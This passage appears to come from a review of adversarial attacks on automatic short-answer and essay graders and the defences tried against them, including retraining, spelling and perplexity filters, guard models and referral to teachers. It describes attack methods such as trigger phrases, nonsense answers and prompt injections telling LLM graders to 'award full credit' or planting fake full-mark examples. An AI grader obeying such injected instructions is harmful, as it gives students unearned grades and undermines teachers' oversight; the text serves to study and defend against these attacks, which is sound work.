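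The phrases that raised scores generally worked more often on shorter essays, as the calculation predicts. The phrases that lowered scores worked more often on longer essays, and worked best on questions 7 and 8, which have the widest score ranges. If length were the main cause, both kinds of phrase should have worked better on short essays. The table also counts only how many scores moved, not how far. For both reasons, it is poor evidence that word weight matters.

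The *AdvJudge-Zero* results fit the word-weight explanation better, because text with no content usually lost much of its effect when added to a real wrong answer. However, the wrong answer also gave the grader something to reject, which could explain the weaker effect too.

Willms and Padó's long random strings passed far more often than their short ones, which shows that shorter answers aren't easier to fake in general. This is consistent with the calculation, which concerns adding a word to an existing text.

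### Matching compared with classifying

Bexte and colleagues compared the two designs in 2022, but only on accuracy. With the full ASAP-SAS training data, the BERT classifier had a kappa of 0.75. The similarity-based grader had 0.74 when it chose the score whose answers were most similar on average, and 0.72 when it copied the score of the single nearest answer. In 2023, Bexte and colleagues tested two supposed advantages of similarity-based grading, that it needs less training data and transfers better to new questions, and the results supported neither. They left vulnerability to adversarial answers for future work.

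Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues call similarity-based graders especially vulnerable, but they don't compare the designs either. They cite attacks on individual graders, some of which weren't similarity-based.

The researchers' own experiments come closest to comparing similarity-based grading with direct classification. They also trained four medical versions of BERT to classify answers as correct or incorrect. After training on all three kinds of simulated answer, the four models had false acceptance rates within about one percentage point of ACTA's. When the researchers left mixed answers out of the training, ACTA accepted 6.7% of them and the other models accepted between 8.0% and 9.3%. These results don't suggest that similarity-based grading is the weaker design. But the researchers don't report separate results for the four models before this training, so it is unknown how they originally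 compared with ACTA.

Results from separate studies can't show which design is more exposed because they vary so much within each design. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues tested per-question classifiers on ASAP-SAS question 2 and found some that rejected all random general words and one that rejected none. Willms and Padó's RoBERTa, a reference-matched grader, accepted between 2.5% and 67% of random strings, depending on their length and the dataset.

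If the grader copies the score of the nearest scored answer, an attacker needs to get close to only one of perhaps a thousand good answers. If it compares average similarities, the attacker's answer has to resemble a whole group. Bexte and colleagues found that comparing new answers with just 60 scored answers, instead of more than 1,000, lowered kappa by only about 0.01. A school could therefore give attackers fewer targets with little loss of accuracy, though nobody has tested whether this would make the grader harder to fool.

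A reference-matched grader can also mark answers to many questions with one model, so a single trigger might work on all of them. Results from essay grading suggest that an attacker might not need a new trigger for each per-question classifier either. Singla and colleagues found that about 80% of the triggers they found on one essay question also worked on others.

### Essay scorers accept irrelevant text too

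Automatic scorers can also be fooled on long texts. In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) inserted song lyrics, political speeches, false statements and other irrelevant text into essays, which should have lowered their scores. For the five kinds of addition that human raters checked, between 72% and 92% of the raters gave a lower score, but the automatic scorers often didn't. Averaged over all kinds of addition, a BERT-based scorer gave higher scores to 36.5% of the altered essays, a memory network to 50%, and a recurrent network to only 8.6%.

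The researchers also tried essays generated by a program that strings together obscure words around three keywords. One includes the words "Humanity will always deplete water". All of these essays deserved the minimum score, but the BERT-based scorer gave them an average of 10.8 on a scale of 2 to 12 for one question, and 53 out of 60 for another.

Singla and colleagues conclude that additions affect longer essays less. On question 8, where essays averaged 710 words, irrelevant additions raised scores by 3% of the scale or lowered them by 5%. On question 4, where essays averaged 109 words, they raised scores by 25% or lowered them by 34%. The researchers made the additions proportional to essay length. If an essay grows by a quarter, the new words make up a fifth of the result whether it began with 109 words or 710. The greater weight of each word in a short text therefore can't explain the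 difference.

The score scales are a more likely cause. One point is a third of the scale on question 4, which has a maximum of 3 points, but only a sixtieth on question 8. Question 4 also asks about a text that pupils had read, while question 8 asks for a story. An irrelevant passage may stand out more in an answer that should stay close to a source.

These results also can't be compared with a false acceptance rate, which measures how often wrong answers are accepted as correct. An essay whose score rises from 40 to 43 out of 60 has gained from the attack, but it wasn't simply wrong beforehand.

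### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have used the same attack and the same measure to compare essay scorers with short-answer graders, or reference-matched graders with per-question classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) shows how such a comparison could be made. It reports a common set of attacks on three kinds of model: retrievers, which compare a search query with a passage by cosine similarity; rerankers, which read the two together; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's responses. Retrievers resemble similarity-based graders, and rerankers resemble BERT-type graders. For attacks that edit words, the researchers count a success when a text that should lose outscores one that should win, and they record how many edits this took. They try 256 candidate texts at each of up to 512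 steps, because a weaker search can make models look more robust than they are.

For grading, the experiment could combine ASAP-SAS, whose answers average 27 to 66 words, with the four ASAP-AES questions about a text, whose answers average 109 to 180. The scales are similar, with a maximum of two or three points in ASAP-SAS and three or four on these essay questions. It would need the following steps:

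1. Build a reference-matched grader and a per-question classifier from the same language model, with the same scored answers for training. Check that they grade honest answers about equally well.
2. Select answers that human graders scored zero and that both graders reject, so that base errors don't count as successes.
3. Add three words to every answer in one test, and enough words to lengthen it by a quarter in another. If the weight of each word is what matters, the three words should work better on short answers, while the proportional additions should work about equally well at all lengths.
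4. Use neutral words, words copied from the question and searched triggers, with the same number of search attempts for every grader. Choose the triggers on one set of answers and test them on another.
5. Have people who don't know which answers were altered grade them again, and discard any that now deserve credit.
6. Report the share of the remaining answers that earn at least one point.

The questions would still differ in more than length, so the researchers could ask different groups of students to answer the same question in one sentence or in a full page. The results would support the claim that reference-matched graders are especially vulnerable if those graders accepted more of the altered answers than classifiers did at every length. They would support the same claim about short answers if both types of grader accepted more of the altered short answers than of the altered long ones.

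## Trials of defences and what they cost honest students

Ding and colleagues tried six countermeasures after their nonsense answers fooled two per-question graders. Several blocked a lot of nonsense but often made the grading of real answers less accurate. Later studies retrained graders on adversarial answers, screened answers for hidden instructions, or passed doubtful answers to teachers.

### Changing the features and the training data

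Shuffled answers and random words have no grammar, so Ding and colleagues gave their support vector machine information about sentence structure. A parser linked each word to the word it depends on, and the 1,000 most frequent links in the training answers became extra features. One feature recorded that "koala" and "panda" were joined by "and". The rejection rate rose by less than two percentage points, and even less for text from GPT-2, which is mostly grammatical. Adding sequences of parts of speech didn't help, and the grader then accepted more of the text built from general English.

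Removing features worked much better. Without letter sequences and single words, the support vector machine used only answer length and sequences of two to five words. It then rejected every adversarial answer of most kinds, and accepted less than 40% of those built from word sequences.

However, letter sequences let the grader give credit for "bambboo". Without them, one misspelled word in the middle of a long answer spoils all 14 of the two- to five-word sequences that contain it. Ding and colleagues warn that rejecting unusual language in this way can discriminate against some groups of students. Removing the letter-level input from their recurrent network raised its rejection rate by only about 15%, and only for text built from letter sequences and random words.

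For adversarial training, the researchers added 1,000 nonsense answers, labelled as wrong, to the training data. Shuffled correct answers gave the best trade-off. They raised the average rejection rate across all kinds of nonsense, and kappa on real answers fell less than with the other changes compared. This is probably because a shuffled answer contains all the right words, so the grader can only learn to reject it by relying less on individual words.

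The retrained grader was still vulnerable, and retraining may have made it less fair to some honest students. Human graders might give credit for some of the shuffled answers, but the training data labels all of them as wrong. A grader trained this way could become stricter with students who know the content but write broken sentences. Kappa dropped only slightly, but it is measured across the whole class and wouldn't show whether this had happened.

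### Filters and false alarms

A filter leaves the grader unchanged and flags suspicious answers for a person to check. Ding and colleagues tested one that counts the words in an answer that are not in a spelling dictionary. They had expanded the dictionary with the vocabulary of the student answers, after correcting the spelling. At the best threshold, the filter flagged about 3.6% of real answers.

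They give this threshold as a non-word rate of 86%. Read literally, that would mean about one real answer in 28 is almost entirely non-words, which is hard to believe. They may have meant that at least 86% of the words must be real. If so, the filter would flag a 50-word answer with eight misspellings. It would also miss most nonsense made of real words, which 14 of the 25 generation methods produce.

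Their other filter used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model:

PP = [ P(w₁) · P(w₂) · … · P(w_N) ]^(−1/N)

Here P(wᵢ) is the i-th word's share of all words in the training answers. A single word that never occurred there has a probability of zero and makes the answer's perplexity infinite, and the filter rejected every answer with infinite perplexity. It caught more nonsense than the spelling filter but also rejected more than half of the real answers. Giving unseen words a small probability would reduce the false alarms. It wouldn't help against shuffled answers, because the product of the word probabilities is the same in any order.

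A rate of 3.6% sounds low, but most students don't submit nonsense. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are nonsense and the other 990 are honest. The spelling filter flags about 36 of the honest ones. Even if it also catches all 10 nonsense answers, 78% of the 46 flagged answers are honest. If π is the share of nonsense among all answers, r the share of nonsense that the filter catches and f the share of honest answers that it flags, then

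share of flagged answers that are nonsense = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If the filter catches all nonsense (r = 1) and flags 3.6% of honest answers (f = 3.6%), nonsense would have to make up about 3.5% of all answers before half of the flags were right. The filter is still useful for choosing answers for a teacher to read, since the teacher would read 46 instead of 1,000. If it gave zeros automatically, it would fail 36 honest answers to stop 10 nonsense ones. The perplexity filter would flag at least 495 honest answers, so it would save the teacher only about half of the reading.

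### Retraining a medical grader

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues retrained ACTA, the similarity-based medical grader, on simulated answers labelled as wrong. In one experiment, they added 70% of the answers from all three strategies to the training data and tested ACTA on the other 30%. In another, they trained it on answers from two strategies and tested it on answers from the third.

Another trial combined ACTA with four classifiers built on medical versions of BERT. The combined grader used either a majority vote or ridge regression, which gives each model a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting. The table shows the false acceptance rates in percent.

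| Simulated answers | Before | All in training: ACTA | Vote | Ridge | Strategy left out: ACTA | Vote | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words from the description | 6.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Case summary | 18.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Right and wrong diagnoses mixed | 43.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

When the training data included all three strategies, false acceptances fell sharply. This was a fairly easy test, because the training and test answers came from the same 71 questions. ACTA copies the label of the most similar scored answer, so a test answer made from a patient description could match a training answer made from the same description. A new exam question wouldn't have such matches until someone generated them, although a program can do this with little effort.

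Leaving a strategy out of the retraining better shows how ACTA would handle an unforeseen trick. Two of the strategies still became much less successful when left out, but random words passed slightly more often than before the retraining. Training on the two more successful strategies didn't help against random words, while training on the two less successful ones cut the success rate of mixed answers from 43.5% to 6.7%. These figures don't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that ACTA learns most from the strategies that worked best against it.

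The amount of training data may be a better explanation. The researchers had 14,657 answers made of random words but only 1,157 from the other two strategies together, so without the random words they had few simulated answers to add to roughly 26,000 real ones.

Combining models helped a little, except against mixed answers that were not in the training data, where neither combination did better than ACTA alone. Only ridge regression clearly reduced the rate for random words when the training data didn't include them.

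It is uncertain how much the retraining affected honest students. Before it, ACTA's errors on real answers equalled about 3.1% of the correct answers it accepted. The researchers give the F1 score after retraining only as a rounded 0.98, which is consistent with an error figure anywhere from 3.0% to 5.1%. The number of errors could therefore have risen by about 60% without being visible in the rounded score. The score also doesn't separate wrong answers accepted from right answers rejected.

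A grader trained against mixed answers might also reject correct answers that look like lists of diagnoses. For example, one correct answer in the study, "systemic sclerosis (scleroderma)", gives two names for one disease. The researchers warn that such training must not penalise legitimate ways of answering or the language of non-native speakers, but they don't report results for separate groups of students.

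### Protection against other attacks

Tamber and colleagues tested much more thoroughly whether training against one attack protects against others, but they used search and chatbot models, not graders. The closest of these to a BERT-type grader is the reranker, which scores search results.

For most attacks, they trained the model with an extra penalty:

penalty = w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here s(x) is the model's score for the original text, s(x′) is its score for the altered text, and w sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raised the score. The table compares five versions of the reranker under two attacks. One added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeded if the score went up. The other used gradients to change an irrelevant passage token by token until the passage ranked first or the attack reached 512 steps.

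| Trained against | Added sentence succeeded | Token changes succeeded | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.1% | 97.9% | 62 |
| Typos and moved, doubled or deleted words | 23.0% | 95.2% | 106 |
| Token changes | 21.8% | 88.3% | 178 |
| Added text | 0.2% | 100% | 52 |
| A combination of methods | 0.3% | 94.5% | 151 |

Training against added text nearly eliminated that attack but made attacks that change tokens slightly easier. Training against token changes left added text about as effective as before. Training against both protected well against both attacks, though attackers with enough attempts still nearly always succeeded with token changes.

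For short-answer grading, this suggests that a grader trained to reject trigger phrases may still accept a repeated answer, a list of diagnoses or a shuffled sentence. The ACTA results suggest the same, since success against two unfamiliar strategies didn't extend to the third. A school should therefore test a retrained grader on attacks it wasn't trained on.

The combined training raised the reranker's average score on standard search tests from 61.5 to 62.4, while the models that rate chatbot responses slipped from 63.3 to 62.9. The loss of accuracy that Ding and colleagues found may therefore be avoidable. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of penalty on a short-answer grader, where it would suit additions that never deserve credit, such as repetition.

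### Warnings and guard models for prompted graders

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested two defences to protect prompted language models from answers that contain instructions to the grader. The first added warnings to the grading prompt, for example that everything between two markers is a student's answer and that the grader must ignore any instructions in it. The second used PIGuard, a separate model that checks each answer for such instructions before grading.

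The table shows the percentage of attacks that still raised the score. The written instructions were short demands such as "award full credit", and the fake examples were 32 invented gradings that gave full marks to poor answers.

| Grader | Written instructions: warnings | PIGuard | Fake examples: warnings | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 6.3 | 72.8 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3 | 22.2 | 56.3 | 23.0 |
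| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 40.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 4.1 | 84.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9 | 7.0 | 72.7 | 18.2 |

The warnings changed the scores of honest students' answers by less than 1% on average, but most of the graders remained vulnerable to attack. PIGuard did much better, although its figures assume that each flagged answer gets the score it would have had without the attack. In practice, someone would have to remove the injected instructions and grade the rest of the answer.

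Judging by its precision and recall on written instructions, PIGuard flagged only roughly 0.4% of honest answers. Among 990 honest answers and 10 with instructions, it would flag about four of the honest ones and catch nine of the 10 with instructions. A second guard model, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the written instructions but only 3% of the fake examples.

These tools look for instructions, so they are unlikely to flag an answer that says only "Solution" or one with an extra adverb. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, retraining reduced the problem of near-empty answers, but a school that uses a company's model usually can't retrain it.

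### Sending uncertain answers to people

Referral works with any kind of grader. The program grades only the answers it is confident about and leaves the rest to a teacher. Filighera and colleagues recommend it as a defence against inserted adjectives and adverbs. Four studies show how much work it leaves for teachers:

- Schneider and colleagues tried their two similarity thresholds on a dataset of about 10 million answers from a commercial learning platform.
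- *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* had Qwen 2.5-72B grade each SciEntsBank answer ten times and referred those on which the runs disagreed.
- Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, combined several signs of confidence from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, with information about how people had graded similar answers.
- Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, adjusted a model's confidence to match its actual accuracy and retrained it on teachers' corrections.

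| Study | Graded automatically | Quality of those grades |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | all | 86.5% accurate |
| | 62% | 92% accurate |
| | just over 10% | about 98% accurate, no correct answer failed |
| *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* | 98.2% | 77.4% accurate |
| | 85.6% | 81.1% accurate |
| Cong and colleagues | all | 70.4% accurate |
| | 60% | about 90% accurate |
| Raikote and colleagues | 35–65% | kappa of at least 0.80 |

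Schneider and colleagues found that a teacher who wanted accuracy close to a human grader's and no unfair fails would still have to read almost 90% of the answers.

These figures are for ordinary answers, and an adversarial answer may not make the grader less confident. In the Qwen results, only about 52% of the answers that the strictest rule added to the teacher's pile had been graded correctly, so the rule did find cases where the model was guessing. But it missed about 73% of the model's errors, because all ten runs had given the same wrong grade. Attacks can also produce such consistent errors. When Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote of five gradings, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted about half of the near-empty answers.

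Cong and colleagues found that the model's confidence was not enough to show which grades to trust, and that the probability it gave to its chosen label was the weakest sign. Adding information about similar answers helped, but their method assigns every new answer to the nearest group, even one that resembles no group. Random text could therefore look safe if it landed in a group of answers that people had graded consistently. A minimum similarity, like the one ACTA uses, would help prevent this.

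Students could also adapt by listing only the adverbs that earned an immediate pass rather than a referral. The defence would still reduce the number of usable words, since most of the successful insertions in the BERT study produced low-confidence grades.

### Query limits and secrecy

Filighera and colleagues suggest limiting how often students can get feedback, so that nobody can test hundreds of versions of an answer. With a limit of ten submissions a day, one student would need 50 days to try 500 insertions, but a class of 30 that shared its results would need less than two. The limit also leaves honest students with less practice.

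Showing students only a score also makes it harder to search for an attack that works. Li and colleagues had a language model write instructions to the grader and improve them using only the scores. These worked less well and less consistently than handwritten instructions, probably because a score doesn't show why an attempt failed. But the handwritten instructions needed no practice, and neither does repeating an answer or listing several diagnoses.

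Keeping the model secret has similar limits. It makes trigger phrases less reliable, because only some of the phrases found using a substitute model also work on the real grader. But it offers little protection against simple strategies, such as the instructions in Li and colleagues' study, which worked without any knowledge of the model, the question or the marking scheme.

Keeping a grading model secret also disadvantages honest students. Filighera and colleagues point out that students need to understand why they got a grade to accept it and learn from it. A student who can't see the reasons has less evidence for contesting an unfair fail. A school could keep the model and its confidence thresholds secret while still giving students the reference answer and a way to appeal.

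### Who falls under suspicion

Filters and referral both end with a person reading the answer, and people have biases. In the study by Filighera and colleagues, the human graders who tended to suspect weak writers had not been taught what manipulated answers look like. The researchers think each grader developed a personal theory of cheating.

One of the two answers the study identifies as most suspicious was a pupil's unaltered explanation of how to test a rock for calcite. It began, "He would put vinegar on the rock get the strange then is quiet it". The reference answer was to put acid on the rock and see whether it fizzes, so the pupil had the right method. Two of the four graders who saw the answer would have taken action over it. Among the altered answers, suspicion was only weakly related to how natural or correct the writing seemed.

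A spelling filter would make this bias worse, because it flags badly spelled answers to the teacher as suspicious. The false alarms would also fall unevenly across a class. If they all fell on the weakest tenth of spellers, an overall rate of 3.6% would mean that 36% of those students' answers were flagged. A teacher who repeatedly saw the same names might take this as evidence of cheating.

Filighera and colleagues recommend teaching human graders what real attacks look like. They believe this could reduce the discrimination, but they didn't test it. A school could also separate grading from the search for cheats. If the teacher graded flagged answers mixed with ordinary ones, on content alone and without seeing the flags, nonsense would still get zero and the pupil with the vinegar would get credit for the method. The teacher would have to read more answers, but a false alarm would no longer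 make them suspect an honest student.
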